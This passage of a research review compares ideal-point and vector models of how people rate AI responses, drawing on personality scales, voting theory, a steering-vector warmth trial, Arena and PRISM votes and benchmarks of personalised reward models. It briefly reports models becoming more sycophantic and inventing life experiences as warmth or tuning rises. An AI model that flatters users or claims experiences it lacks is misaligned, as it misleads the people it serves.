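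Stark, Chernyshenko and colleagues (2006), in *Item Responding in Personality Assessment*, fitted two ideal-point models and two dominance models to answers from the Sixteen Personality Factor Questionnaire, a standard personality test. The ideal-point models fitted as well or better. Stark and colleagues explain that these models can fit steadily rising response curves but don't require them. The result is weak evidence for peaks, because models that allow both peaked and rising curves should fit about as well as models that allow only rising ones, even if every true curve rises.

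Chernyshenko, Stark and colleagues looked at practical value in a follow-up study, *Constructing Personality scales under the Assumptions of an Ideal Point*. They built scales from a large pool of statements about orderliness using a traditional method, a dominance model and an ideal-point model. They found the ideal-point approach more flexible and reported that it did not harm the validity of the scores, which is a weaker result than an improvement in validity.

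Drasgow, Chernyshenko and Stark (2010), in *75 years After Likert*, argued that ideal-point methods are superior for personality assessment, and the journal published replies. Spector and Brannick (2010), in *If Thurstone Was Right, What Happens When We Factor Analyze Likert Scales?*, agreed that an unfolding model can represent ratings of attitude and personality better than a dominance model. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, in *Issues not to be overlooked in the dominance versus ideal point controversy*, accepted that some statements fit an ideal-point model but objected to using one for all of them.

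One of their objections is that only statements describing a moderate level of a trait can distinguish the two models. With extreme statements, nearly everyone is on the same side of the peak, so both models fit about equally well. But good moderate statements are hard to write. For example, someone who rejects a statement about owning a daily organizer but struggling to keep it current may be rejecting either part.

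Another objection is that several rising curves can together look like a peak. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares give the example "I enjoy chatting quietly with a friend at a café". Agreement might peak at moderate extraversion. Or the statement might measure both introversion and warmth, with more of either always making agreement more likely. Agreement would still be highest in the middle if the least extraverted people tend to lack warmth and the most extraverted lack introversion. They conclude that model fit alone can't decide between the two explanations and that researchers also need a good theory of the statements.

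In *Improving the Measurement of Psychological Variables*, Drasgow, Chernyshenko and Stark (2010) answered the replies by arguing that correctly modelling how people respond is critical in four applications, including adaptive tests and checks for biased questions. This is a reason to find out which model is right, but the models are still hard to tell apart.

The most important objection for AI feedback is that choices between two options can't distinguish ideal-point models from dominance models. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares cite a 2001 proof of this by Tsai and Böckenholt. As in the earlier expansion of the squared distance, the term −a² cancels when a person at position a chooses between two statements. For a statement at position b, the rest of the ideal-point score is a straight line in a, with slope 2b and intercept −b². A dominance model that gives each statement its own slope and intercept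 can therefore reproduce every choice probability of the ideal-point model.

Raters of AI responses also choose between two options, so the same problem arises whenever an analyst estimates the positions of the responses from the choices. The analyst can avoid it by measuring the attribute, such as length, separately from the choices. If a rater picks 200-word answers over both 100-word and 400-word ones, and does so across many different answers that are otherwise similar, the rater's preference peaks at some intermediate length. A single 200-word answer wouldn't be enough to show this, because it might be better written than the others.

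The personality debate is also limited as evidence about preferences, because agreeing that a statement describes you differs from wanting what it describes. A moderately organized person may agree most with a moderate statement and still want an assistant that is as organized as possible.

### Elections and deliberation

Researchers who study election ballots usually ask whether the candidates can be put in one order, such as left to right, along which the voters' rankings are single-peaked. The order has to be the same for everyone, because any one ranking is single-peaked along some order, such as that voter's own order from favourite to least favourite. With nine candidates, a shared order allows only 256 of the 362,880 possible rankings.

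Sui, Francois-Nienaber and Boutilier (2013), in *Multi-Dimensional Single-Peaked Consistency and Its Approximations*, searched for the best-fitting candidate orders in two sets of real ballots. The rankings were far from single-peaked along any one order but nearly single-peaked when the candidates had positions on two axes. Part of that improvement is automatic, because single-peakedness restricts fewer pairs of candidates when there are two axes. A voter then has to prefer candidate x to candidate y only if x is between the voter's favourite and y on both axes.

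People may come to share an order by talking. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, used data from Deliberative Polls, in which a sample of citizens answers a survey, reads briefing material, discusses the issue in groups and answers the survey again. They measured the largest share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked along one common order. This share tended to rise after deliberation, and it rose more on issues that had received less public attention. The participants didn't generally come to agree more about what to do, so growing agreement doesn't fully explain the change. AI raters typically work alone and may see a kind of task for the first time, so they are more like the participants before deliberation.

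Richard Niemi found in a simulation that a consistent majority ranking is more likely when a larger share of voters have single-peaked preferences, even if some do not. Feld and Grofman explain this result in *Partial Single-Peakedness*. But the simulation had only three alternatives, and with three, even voters who rank at random have single-peaked preferences along a given order two-thirds of the time.

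Individual voters may still have peaks. A voter may have a favourite position on taxes and another on immigration, and these can produce a ranking that doesn't fit a single left-to-right line. An analyst interested in the length of AI responses doesn't need to search for an order, because they can order the responses by word count.

### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

The best evidence that reactions to AI have a peak comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied how strongly a language model acted as if it was seeking a relationship with its user, through humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, self-disclosure and signs of interest in the person.

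They did this with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they trained and added to the model's internal activations. Multiplying the vector by a strength λ makes the behaviour stronger or weaker. At λ = −1 the model is cold and formal, at 0 it behaves as usual, and at +1 it is as warm and social as the trial allowed. The trial used five strengths, from −1 to +1 in steps of 0.5. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one strength each, about 400 per strength. The participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks and rated it after each conversation on scales from 0 to 100.

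Averaged over the month, people rated the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0). But both ratings peaked at moderate strength and were lower for the most relationship-seeking version.

The drop at the highest values of λ doesn't seem to come from a fault in the steering. In a preliminary study with 297 people, perceived relationship-seeking rose steadily with λ, while the coherence of the text showed no significant linear trend.

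Helpfulness ratings differed by only 0.2 points between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions, and the difference was not significant. This result fits either a flat curve or a symmetrical peak, because if helpfulness peaked at λ = 0 and fell equally on both sides, the two sides would also have equal averages.

With experience, people also came to like the relationship-seeking versions less and the relationship-avoiding ones more. In the first session, they found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Most comparison data come from single conversations, so an ideal point estimated from such data may be too far towards warmth for someone who uses the system every day.

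### A peak in the average is not a peak in each person

Each participant in the month-long trial met only one strength, so nobody's own curve can be read off the data. Random assignment makes the five groups comparable, which means that the trial does estimate the average person's reaction at each strength. But an average can peak where no individual does. Here is an invented example with two equally large groups:

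| | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who like warmth | 50 | 70 | 74 |
| People who dislike warmth | 70 | 66 | 46 |
| Average | 60 | 68 | 60 |

Average liking peaks clearly at moderate strength, even though everyone in the first group likes the strong version best and everyone in the second group likes the weak version best. This happens because the first group's liking levels off as warmth increases, while the second group doesn't mind some warmth but strongly dislikes a lot of it.

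The trial still rules out models in which each person's rating is a personal baseline plus a personal weight times the same rising function of λ, as in a vector model with relationship-seeking as its only attribute. In such models, the average rating is the average baseline plus the average weight times that function, so it can only rise, fall or stay flat. The peak in the average must therefore come from individual peaks, curves that bend differently for different people (as in the table), more than one attribute, or some combination of these.

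The third possibility is quite plausible, because the steering vector changes many things at once. If friendliness always pleases people, invented life experiences always put them off, and the inventions become frequent only at high strengths, liking will peak along λ even though it has no peak along either attribute. Kirk and colleagues also report that the model's sycophancy rose with λ, from 37% on their measure at λ = −1.5 to 89% at +1.5.

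The reverse mistake is also possible, since individuals can have peaks even when the average rises steadily. Suppose half of the participants have an ideal of λ = 0.5 and the other half an ideal of λ = 2, warmer than any version they could be shown. If scores fall with the squared distance from the ideal, the average score peaks at the average ideal, 1.25. The average would therefore rise from −1 to +1, even though half of the participants prefer the version at 0.5 to the one at 1.

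Finding a person's peak requires that person to judge several strengths. In Kirk and colleagues' preliminary study, participants talked to four versions of the model at once and ranked them by preference. One could count how many people put an intermediate strength first and ranked the strengths on each side lower the further they were from it. Random rankings would show this pattern a quarter of the time, since 6 of the 24 possible rankings have it. The study's ratings analysis gave each participant a separate baseline but the same curve, so it describes only the average shape.

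### What votes on Arena can show

A much larger dataset contains choices by people with clearly different tastes. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) uses votes from Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see responses from two anonymous language models, and then pick one, declare a tie or reject both. The paper fits its choice model to 115,396 of these comparisons, with responses from 105 language models.

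For style, their model is a vector model with a logistic link. Each user has a weight on each of 13 features, including length, lists, emoji and tone, and the weights also shift with the prompt. Fradkin and colleagues don't estimate the weights of particular users. They assume that each weight follows a normal distribution across users, and they estimate its average and spread:

| Feature | Average weight | Standard deviation across users | Users with the opposite taste |
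|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9% prefer shorter |
| Tables | 0.16 | 0.78 | 42% prefer none |
| Emoji | 0.10 | 0.99 | 46% prefer none |
| Bold text | 0.06 | 0.26 | about 41% prefer less |

Users evidently differ a lot, and a single shared weight would misdescribe many of them. But the percentages come from the fitted normal curves, not from counting people, and a normal curve always has some users on each side of zero.

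This model could not have detected peaks in style preferences. It records tables and emoji only as present or absent, so someone who likes one emoji and hates ten has to count as either liking or disliking emoji. Length can take intermediate values, but the score is linear in the logarithm of the number of tokens (the word-like units of text that a language model processes). The model therefore has to treat each user as wanting answers to be either as long as possible or as short as possible.

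Suppose everybody has the same ideal length, a. Let y be a response's log length in standard deviations from the average, and let its score be −c(y − a)². Two responses with log lengths y and z and midpoint m then differ in score by 2c(a − m)(y − z), as in the earlier calculation for response times. A model that is linear in length treats 2c(a − m) as the user's weight on length, but this quantity changes from pair to pair because m does, even though a is fixed. The user therefore seems to prefer the longer response when both are short and the shorter one when both are very long.

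If c = 0.21, a = 0.92 and the lengths of the two responses in a pair are unrelated, the apparent weights have a mean of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.30, the same values that Fradkin and colleagues estimated. Judging from the spread of lengths in their data, the shared ideal would be roughly 1,100 tokens. Two answers to the same prompt tend to have similar lengths, which would change the numbers somewhat, and there is no particular reason to think that all Arena users share one ideal. The calculation only shows that differences between users' weights in a linear model aren't evidence against peaks.

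Fradkin and colleagues treat every vote as coming from a new person and acknowledge that some of the estimated spread may reflect a user's tastes changing from one comparison to the next. A better test would link each user's votes and add a squared term for length. They did try a squared term for the models' scores on intelligence benchmarks. Its coefficient was 0 (standard error 0.01), so they found no sign that users' average liking for a model peaks at some level of capability.

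### Length and formality

Another dataset, PRISM, does link people's judgments. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed it in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. In PRISM, 1,396 people rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. Each person had several conversations and, in the first turn of each, rated up to four answers to the same prompt. They also wrote comments, some of which asked for shorter or longer answers.

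People who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, and people who asked for longer answers gave it more. This was true even when the request came from an earlier conversation, so the difference seems to be a lasting one between people, not just between prompts. This pattern fits a vector model, in which people put different weights on length, but it also fits an ideal-point model, because a lower ideal length means a lower apparent weight on length for any given pair of answers.

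The models would make different predictions if the same people also rated much longer answers. Half of the responses in PRISM had 57 words or fewer, so someone whose ideal is 200 words would usually have rated the longer answer higher. On Arena, where responses averaged 800 tokens in Fradkin and colleagues' data, the same person would often have picked the shorter one. A vector model fitted to PRISM would get those choices wrong.

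PRISM probably has too few ratings per person to locate individual peaks. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found stable differences in how much people cared about length, but the median participant had only six conversations, and estimates of individual weights were poor. Fitting an ideal length and a scale factor would require estimating two numbers per person instead of one.

The ideal length also depends on the question, so a fixed ideal length for each rater would be too crude. On Arena, a response one standard deviation longer beats an otherwise identical one 60% of the time for an average user and prompt. This rises to 66% for prompts one standard deviation higher on a scale that Fradkin and colleagues derived from the prompts' embeddings.

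Evidence on formality is thinner. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the coldest versions were also the most formal, and people liked them less than the moderately warm ones. But formality, humour and claims of emotion all changed together, so the trial can't show whether formality alone has a peak. Fradkin and colleagues measure reading ease and find that the average user slightly prefers easier text. Reading ease is at best a rough stand-in for informality, and its effect, too, is modelled as a straight line.

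### Accuracy is different

Fradkin and colleagues also had a language model score each response for factual accuracy from 0 to 10. When two responses are otherwise the same, an average user picks one scored 7 over one scored 3 in 73% of comparisons, but picks one scored 10 over one scored 7 in only 57%. The benefit of extra accuracy seems to level off, as Coombs's principle about good things predicts.

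The fitted curve can't be evidence against a peak, because Fradkin and colleagues required the score to rise with accuracy. The raw votes have no such restriction. When the two responses had different accuracy scores, the more accurate one won 58% of the time, counting ties as half a win. When they fell in different accuracy bands (0–3, 4–6 or 7–10), the response in the higher band won 64% of the time. These results suggest that raters prefer accuracy on average, but they don't show what individual raters want.

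One less restrictive version of the model let users have negative weights on accuracy and estimated that 10% of users mildly prefer less accurate answers. It fitted the votes about as well as the main model. Another gave users separate tastes for the three accuracy bands, which allows a peak in the middle. It implied that 32% of users prefer a middling answer to a highly accurate one, but it fitted clearly worse than the main model. Errors in the accuracy scores are also a likelier explanation for the 32% figure than a real taste for half-wrong answers. When a second language model checked the scores, it kept only 46% of the middling responses in the middle band and moved 37% to the top one.

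People's stated preferences are consistent with this. On a scale from 0 to 100, PRISM participants rated the importance of factual and informative answers at 89 on average (standard deviation 16) and the importance of creativity at 70 (standard deviation 22). These ratings measure how much people care about an attribute rather than how much of it they want, but few people seem to regard accuracy as optional.

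Accuracy and helpfulness also differ in kind from length, emoji and expressions of warmth, which are amounts and can be too large. Accuracy and helpfulness are evaluations. It makes little sense to want a moderately helpful answer, because an answer that tries to help too much is less helpful for that reason. A very accurate answer may also be long or full of qualifications, but then the problem is the length or the qualifications.

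For evaluations, a score that rises and levels off is a sensible assumption. For amounts, theory makes a peak plausible, and Kirk and colleagues found one in average reactions to relationship-seeking. It is still uncertain whether most individuals have such peaks, and whether those peaks fall within the range of responses that AI systems produce.

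## Which kind of model better predicts the choices of people who rate AI responses?

Several research groups have compared PAL with pooled and weight-based reward models on the same choices. PAL did well in its developers' tests, but weight-based models usually did better in other tests. The models also differed in base network, size and training, so the results are weak evidence about whether raters have ideal points.

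Most of these tests measure accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the response the rater chose. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy. Seen raters are those whose other choices were in the model's training data. For a new rater, the model usually fits only that rater's weights, using a few of their choices.

### PAL's own tests

Chen and colleagues tested PAL on Reddit TL;DR, a dataset in which people compare two summaries of a Reddit post. They replaced the raters' real choices with choices based on length, so that most of the ten most active raters choose the longer summary and the others choose the shorter one. The training set has about 21,000 comparisons, or roughly 2,100 per rater. They used 31 other people as new raters, randomly assigned 70% of them to prefer longer summaries and the rest to prefer shorter ones, and relabelled their comparisons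 to match.

| Model | Accuracy, seen raters | Accuracy, new raters |
|---|---|---|
| PAL-A, small | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| PAL-A, large | 90.0% | 73.4% |
| PAL-B, small | 79.5% | 74.9% |
| PAL-B, large | 92.8% | 91.6% |
| P-DPO, a personalised form of DPO | 91.1% | 54.6% |
| DPO, pooled | 58.9% | 55.4% |

All four PAL models start from OPT-350M, a language model with 350 million parameters. The small versions leave it unchanged, while the large versions retrain it. PAL used ten choices from each new rater.

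PAL-B, which measures angles and is mathematically a weight-based model, scores best. On seen raters, the large version of PAL-A, which measures distance, is less than three points behind. Letting raters differ matters far more than the choice between angles and distance. With a single prototype, so that all raters share one score, the large versions of PAL-A and PAL-B fall to 61% and 60%.

No rater in this dataset prefers responses of medium length. A vector model with one signed weight on word count for each rater would predict almost every label, so an ideal-point model could not do noticeably better on this test.

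PAL-B's lead of more than 36 points on new raters is also less impressive than it looks, because P-DPO uses the same general settings for every new person and so doesn't adapt to them at all. PAL-A's drop from 90% to 73% is harder to explain. The new raters had the same two tastes as the original ones, so the same ideal points should have suited them. Even with 100 choices from each new rater, PAL-A reached only 74%, which suggests a problem with the fitting rather than a shortage of data.

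The base network also had a large effect. When Chen and colleagues replaced OPT-350M with DistilBERT, another small language model, the small PAL-A went from 53% to 73% on seen raters. They suggest that DistilBERT produces better sentence embeddings. Since the score rose 20 points with no change in geometry, differences between methods that use different base networks may come from the networks rather than the geometry.

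PAL-A can work well when data are plentiful. One test simulated 10,000 people for each interest, such as art or mathematics, with up to 1,000 answers per person. Both versions of PAL approached 100% accuracy once they had as many prototypes as there were interests.

Chen and colleagues also used Pick-a-Pic, in which people choose between two AI-generated images. On the first version's test set, PAL-A scored 69.3% and PAL-B 71.1%, compared with 71.9% for PickScore, an established pooled model with over a hundred times as many parameters. On the second version, after Chen and colleagues excluded pairs that overlapped with PickScore's training data, PAL-B scored 70.0% and PickScore 68.0%. But PAL had only one prototype in these tests, so it was also a pooled model. PAL-B's reference point also changes with the prompt, so the 1.8-point gap between PAL-A and PAL-B doesn't isolate the effect of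 using angle instead of distance.

Pick-a-Filter is a dataset with artificially created disagreement. Some of its images were tinted, and the raters were relabelled so that one group liked blue and disliked red, while the other had the opposite taste. When every pair contained a tinted image, PAL-B scored 95.2% and a pooled model 75.4%. This is good evidence for modelling raters separately, but not for ideal points, because one signed weight per rater, for blue against red, would describe these tastes just as well.

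### Tests by other groups

Bose and colleagues compared their own method, LoRe, with PAL, VPL (Variational Preference Learning) and a pooled Bradley-Terry model. In VPL, a network condenses a rater's earlier choices into a list of numbers, which the reward model takes as an extra input. All four methods used the same fixed embeddings. Bose and colleagues don't say which version of PAL they used, but they count each prototype as having as many coordinates as an embedding, which fits PAL-A.

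*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with some of the same data. The table gives each method's accuracy on new raters. In every row, an equal number of other raters supplied the training data.

| Study and data | New raters | Choices from each | Pooled | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues, PersonalLLM (very diverse) | 1,000 simulated | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
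| Bose and colleagues, TL;DR | 20 | 50 | 60.0% | 62.1% | 64.9% | 66.2% |
| Bose and colleagues, PRISM | 643 | about 4 | 61.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 71.0% |
| Xu and colleagues, PersonalLLM (nearly uniform) | 100 simulated | 9 | 89.0% | 89.8% | 85.2% | 94.0% |
| Xu and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | 50 simulated | 10 | 63.2% | 59.6% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| Xu and colleagues, TL;DR | 20 | 50 | 64.3% | 56.9% | 56.4% | 68.4% |
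| Xu and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | 19 | 12 | 78.1% | 61.9% | 58.4% | 78.4% |

Each rater used for training supplied 45 choices for PersonalLLM, 100 for TL;DR, about 4 for PRISM, 50 for HelpSteer2 and 25 for Chatbot Arena. TL;DR here refers to the raters' real choices, which are much harder to predict than labels based on length.

LoRe scored highest in every row of the table, and PAL clearly beat the pooled model only in Bose and colleagues' test on TL;DR. On PRISM, PAL nearly matched LoRe for raters seen in training (70.8% against 71.0%) but fell to 59.0% for new raters.

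Two of the datasets suit LoRe by design. In PersonalLLM, ten existing reward models score each response, and a simulated rater's score is a weighted average of those ten scores, which is LoRe's formula with ten shared functions. HelpSteer2 works the same way with five human ratings of each response, including one for verbosity. Since the weights can't be negative, no simulated rater can count verbosity against a response or prefer a medium amount of it.

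The PersonalLLM raters also disagree less than their description suggests. For each simulated rater, Bose and colleagues paired the highest-scored of eight responses with the lowest-scored. Many of these pairs probably differ in general quality, which would explain how a pooled model gets 86% right even when the raters are described as "very diverse".

LoRe's lead largely disappeared in another comparison on the same datasets. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) appears to have used one small base network, Qwen3-0.6B, for all methods. Lee, Kweon and colleagues describe PAL as an ideal-point method. For new raters in the most diverse PersonalLLM group, PAL scored 89.3%, LoRe 88.6% and the pooled model 90.5%. On PRISM, PAL scored 60.8%, LoRe 59.7% and the pooled model 60.2%. LoRe kept a lead of about two points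 on TL;DR, with 61.0% against 59.1% for PAL and 59.0% for the pooled model.

LoRe therefore went from scoring ten points above the pooled model on PRISM to scoring slightly below it. The two tests used different base networks, so the second isn't a strict replication, but it makes a ten-point benefit from about four choices per person look doubtful.

Lee and colleagues' own method scored highest in all their tests. It uses LoRe's formula but estimates the weights differently. A network takes the rater's choices as input and outputs a range of plausible weights, which is wider when the choices are few or inconsistent. For new raters in the most diverse PersonalLLM setting, it scored 95.1%, 6.5 points higher than LoRe. How a developer estimates a rater's weights can evidently matter more than whether the model uses weights or ideal points.

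Shenfeld and colleagues compared PAL and VPL with PReF, their weight-based method, using Qwen 2.5 0.5B as the base network for all three. They simulated 84 raters by asking GPT-4o to judge responses as someone with two given traits, such as liking concise and formal answers.

| Choices from each new rater | PReF | VPL | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

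Their text describes these figures as areas under the ROC curve, which measure how well scores separate chosen from rejected responses, with 50% for guessing. The caption of their results instead describes them as win rates over responses from the initial model. PAL is far behind on either reading. They describe PAL as a reward based on distance from the rater's point, which matches PAL-A. Every trait in this dataset is one end of a pair, such as verbose or concise, so these raters don't have interior peaks either.

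PAL did worst in *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), where all the fine-tuned methods ran on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B. PAL scored 49%, 49% and 51% in three subject areas, no better than guessing. The pooled model scored between 58% and 61%, and VPL between 58% and 67%.

This benchmark is a poor fit for PAL. It has only one question per person, so Ma and colleagues had to adapt methods that normally learn from several comparisons by the same rater. The benchmark also partly measures general quality. Gemini-3-Flash wrote both responses in each pair, one to cover the points that the person wanted covered and the other to avoid them, but human checkers also rated the rejected responses somewhat lower for general helpfulness (4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, against 4.9 to 5.0). Gemini-3-Flash picked the right response 72% to 76% of the time with no information about the person.

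### What else differed between the models

The assumption that raters have ideal points can't explain why PAL scores below the pooled model, at least for PAL-A, because PAL-A can rank responses exactly as a pooled model does. This happens if its map places all responses on a line in order of pooled score and every rater's ideal point lies beyond the top end. A higher pooled score then means a shorter distance to every rater's ideal point. If PAL-A does worse in practice, the cause must be the base network, the amount of data relative to the size of the model, or the training.

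Differences in the base network probably explain much of the gap in accuracy between methods in Xu and colleagues' comparison. They ran PAL on OPT-350M and VPL on GPT-2, as in the released code for those methods. The pooled model and LoRe used embeddings from Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model already trained on many human preferences. With no further training, Skywork's original score predicted 76.9% of new raters' choices on Chatbot Arena and 64.6% on TL;DR. PAL scored 58.4% and 56.4% after training. Most of LoRe's advantage over PAL therefore existed before either method had learned anything about individual raters. Also, the Chatbot Arena accuracies for PAL and VPL were calculated over all test pairs pooled together, while the others are averages of each rater's accuracy.

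Bose and colleagues avoided this problem by giving all methods the same embeddings, but the networks on top of them differed greatly in size. PAL's map had about 2.4 million parameters, while LoRe had 4,096 for each shared function, or about 20,000 with five functions. The PRISM raters supplied only about 2,500 training comparisons. With nearly a thousand parameters per comparison, PAL's map could easily have picked up peculiarities of the original raters that didn't carry over to new ones. Bose and colleagues also report that PAL's description of a new rater barely changed as the rater supplied more choices.

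Training settings can matter as much as the formula. Xu and colleagues' own method, PerSPL, uses the same formula and embeddings as LoRe, but it also predicts which unlabelled responses each rater would like and adds the confident predictions to the training data. It scored highest in all of their tests, including 70.1% for new raters on TL;DR and 81.0% on Chatbot Arena. When they trained it only on the labelled choices, it still scored 69.5% for seen raters on TL;DR, while LoRe scored 65.3% with the same labels. This four-point difference between two versions of the same formula is larger than many of the differences between methods.

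Shenfeld and colleagues gave each method the same number of tuning runs (eight) and training steps (500), but the learning rate they chose for PAL was a hundredth of the one for PReF and VPL. PAL may have been far from fully trained after 500 steps, although higher learning rates may have made it unstable in the tuning runs.

### Rubrics and sparse data

A personalised model can't do much better than a pooled one if the raters hardly disagree, and developers often collect data in ways that reduce disagreement. They typically give raters a rubric, a set of criteria for choosing. Chen and colleagues point out that the resulting choices reflect the rubric instead of the raters' own preferences. In Pick-a-Pic's training data, different people labelled the same pair in 12,487 cases and disagreed in only 701 (6%). In the validation and test sets, they never disagreed on such pairs.

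The researchers who collected the original TL;DR comparisons also compared each rater's choices with their own and kept only the raters who agreed with them often enough. Most of the data then came from a few people who shared the researchers' view of a good summary. This probably excluded people with unusual tastes in summaries, so small gains from personalisation on TL;DR don't measure how much the general public disagrees.

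Even when raters really disagree, a few choices from each rater may not be enough to reveal it. Suppose that for some kind of pair, half the raters choose the longer response 70% of the time, and the other half choose the shorter one 70% of the time. A model that pools all raters predicts 50% of these choices correctly. A model that assigned every rater to the correct half would predict 70%. A model that assigns each rater by the majority of four earlier choices on such pairs, and guesses when they are tied, places 78% of raters correctly and predicts 61% of their choices. With 20 earlier choices per rater, it predicts 69%.

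If only a quarter of all pairs are of this kind, four choices improve overall accuracy by about three points, even if all four are informative. Standard deviations in these studies are often around one point, so an effect of this size is easy to miss.

When Bose and colleagues increased the number of choices from each TL;DR training rater from 100 to 150, the pooled model's accuracy on new raters rose from 60.0% to 64.3%, while LoRe's rose only from 66.2% to 66.7%. Most of LoRe's advantage in the smaller sample therefore came from using scarce data more efficiently, and not necessarily from representing differences in taste.

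It is also hard to separate personal from general improvement in tests with live users. Shenfeld and colleagues asked 28 volunteers to make 15 choices each, then showed them pairs containing a default GPT-4o response and a revised version that PReF had selected for them. The volunteers preferred the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). But the study did not test revisions selected by a pooled reward, so some of the benefit may have come from revising and selecting responses rather than from personalising them.

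In *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 returning participants preferred fine-tuned models, but tuning on a person's own data added little benefit over tuning on everyone's. Tuning also made the models more sycophantic, relationship-seeking and long-winded. A reward model may therefore predict people's choices accurately partly because it has learned that they choose flattering or longer answers, so higher accuracy alone doesn't make it a better guide to what they want.

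### A fair test

A fair test of ideal points would change only the distance term. Let φ(y) be a list of K attributes of a response, and let each rater u have K weights. The two models are then

$$\text{vector: } r_u(y) = w_u\cdot\varphi(y) \qquad\qquad \text{ideal point: } r_u(y) = w_u\cdot\varphi(y) - c\,\lVert\varphi(y)\rVert^2$$

where c is a positive number that all raters share. The ideal point of rater u is at w_u/(2c). Both models have the same number of parameters per rater, and the ideal-point model has only one more in total. Both should have the same link function and the same restrictions on the weights. If one allowed negative weights and the other did not, this could easily matter more than the squared term.

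The attributes have to stay fixed, because a neural network that could adjust φ might learn the squared term as an attribute. The developer also shouldn't rescale the attribute lists to the same norm, because the squared term would then cancel out.

Measured quantities such as word count or the number of jokes would make better attributes than a general-purpose embedding. For example, researchers could ask a language model to rewrite one answer at five lengths, check that the content stays as similar as possible, and have each rater compare pairs from across the full range of lengths.

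The squared term might improve predictions because the relationship between length and average liking is curved, even if individual ideal points add nothing. The test should therefore include a pooled model with and without the same term. If the term helps the pooled model just as much, there is little evidence that individual ideal points are useful. The test also needs a vector model that uses the logarithm of length, because liking may level off without ever falling. An ideal-point model would have to predict choices better than this vector model, and its fitted peaks would have to lie within the range of lengths that the raters saw.

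Both models should start from the fitted pooled model and get the same number of tuning runs. Neither should then do worse than the pooled model. Raters should also see some pairs twice, so that the developer can estimate how predictable their choices are. If raters make the same choice both times on 80% of repeated pairs, and all pairs are equally difficult, even a perfect model could predict only about 89% of their choices.

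The test set has to be fairly large to detect a small difference in accuracy between the models. Suppose they make different predictions on 10% of pairs, and the ideal-point model is right on 55% of those. Its overall accuracy is then one percentage point higher, and a test set needs about 4,000 comparisons for that difference to reach two standard errors. It needs more if several comparisons come from the same person. Xu and colleagues had 571 test comparisons on Chatbot Arena.

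Accuracy also doesn't account for the probabilities a model assigns. Two models can predict the same choice in every pair but give it different probabilities, and an ideal-point model uses those probabilities to estimate distances. Lee and colleagues found that on PRISM, the pooled model's predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 8.4 percentage points on average, compared with 2.7 for their own method. A test of ideal points should include the same measure for both models, along with the average loss on held-out choices.

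## Which response should be chosen when ideal points differ?

A developer might have to give everyone the same response even after learning every rater's ideal point. Suppose three raters' ideal points are answers of 100, 200 and 900 words. Two reasonable rules for choosing a single length give different results.

If the raters vote on pairs of lengths, 200 words beats every alternative. It beats 400 words by two votes to one. But if each rater's utility is minus the squared distance from their ideal, 400 words has the highest average utility because it is the mean of the three ideal points. Measured in hundreds of words, the squared distances from 400 words are 9, 4 and 25, which average 12.7. From 200 words they are 1, 0 and 49, which average 16.7.

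### The median and the mean

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the median ideal point wins every majority vote if preferences are single-peaked. With an odd number of raters, the median rater and everyone with a shorter ideal make up more than half of the raters. They all like responses less as length increases beyond the median, so they prefer the median to any longer response. The same argument works in the other direction for shorter responses.

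This proof holds without the distance rule because it never compares responses on opposite sides of a rater's peak. If raters follow that rule, the majority ranks any set of responses in the same order as the median rater, because more than half of the raters are always on the median rater's side of the midpoint between two responses.

The case for the mean depends on all raters sharing a scale and on utility falling with the square of distance. If utility fell in proportion to distance instead, the median would also have the highest average utility, because the distances to the raters' ideal points add up to 8 from the median of 200 words and to 10 from the mean of 400 words.

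A pooled Bradley-Terry score follows the Borda count, so it may pick either length depending on the pool of responses. Suppose the pool contains answers of 200, 400 and 1,500 words, and the raters choose without noise. The score ranks the 200-word answers first unless the 1,500-word answers make up more than a third of the pool. Above that share, it ranks the 400-word answers first, even though no rater wants 1,500 words.

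### Reasons to misreport

If the developer asks raters for their ideal lengths and uses the mean, raters have a reason to exaggerate. The rater who wants 900 words can report 2,400 and get 900. The other two can respond by reporting zero. If reports have to be between 0 and 1,000 words, all three end up reporting one of the limits, and the answer is 333 words long, a length that depends mostly on the limits the developer chose.

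If the median is chosen, no rater gains by lying about their ideal length. The rater who wants 900 words is already above the median of 200, so reporting any other length above 200 leaves the median unchanged, and reporting a length below 200 can only lower it.

In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin identified all the rules that use only the reported ideal points, treat all raters alike and never reward a false report, whatever single-peaked preferences the raters have. Each rule takes the median of the n reports and up to n + 1 fixed extra votes, called phantoms. With n − 1 phantoms, the rule also never picks a position when every rater would prefer the same alternative. No set of phantoms reproduces the mean. If a developer adds phantoms at 300 and 500 words to our three raters' reports, the five votes are 100, 200, 300, 500 and 900 words, and the median is 300. A developer can therefore use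 phantoms to move the result towards a default, as long as the developer fixes them before seeing the reports.

Raters of AI responses report choices rather than ideal points, but they can still misrepresent their ideal points by choosing as if they had different ones. Paid annotators have little reason to do this, but users have more reason if they expect their feedback to shape the system they use.

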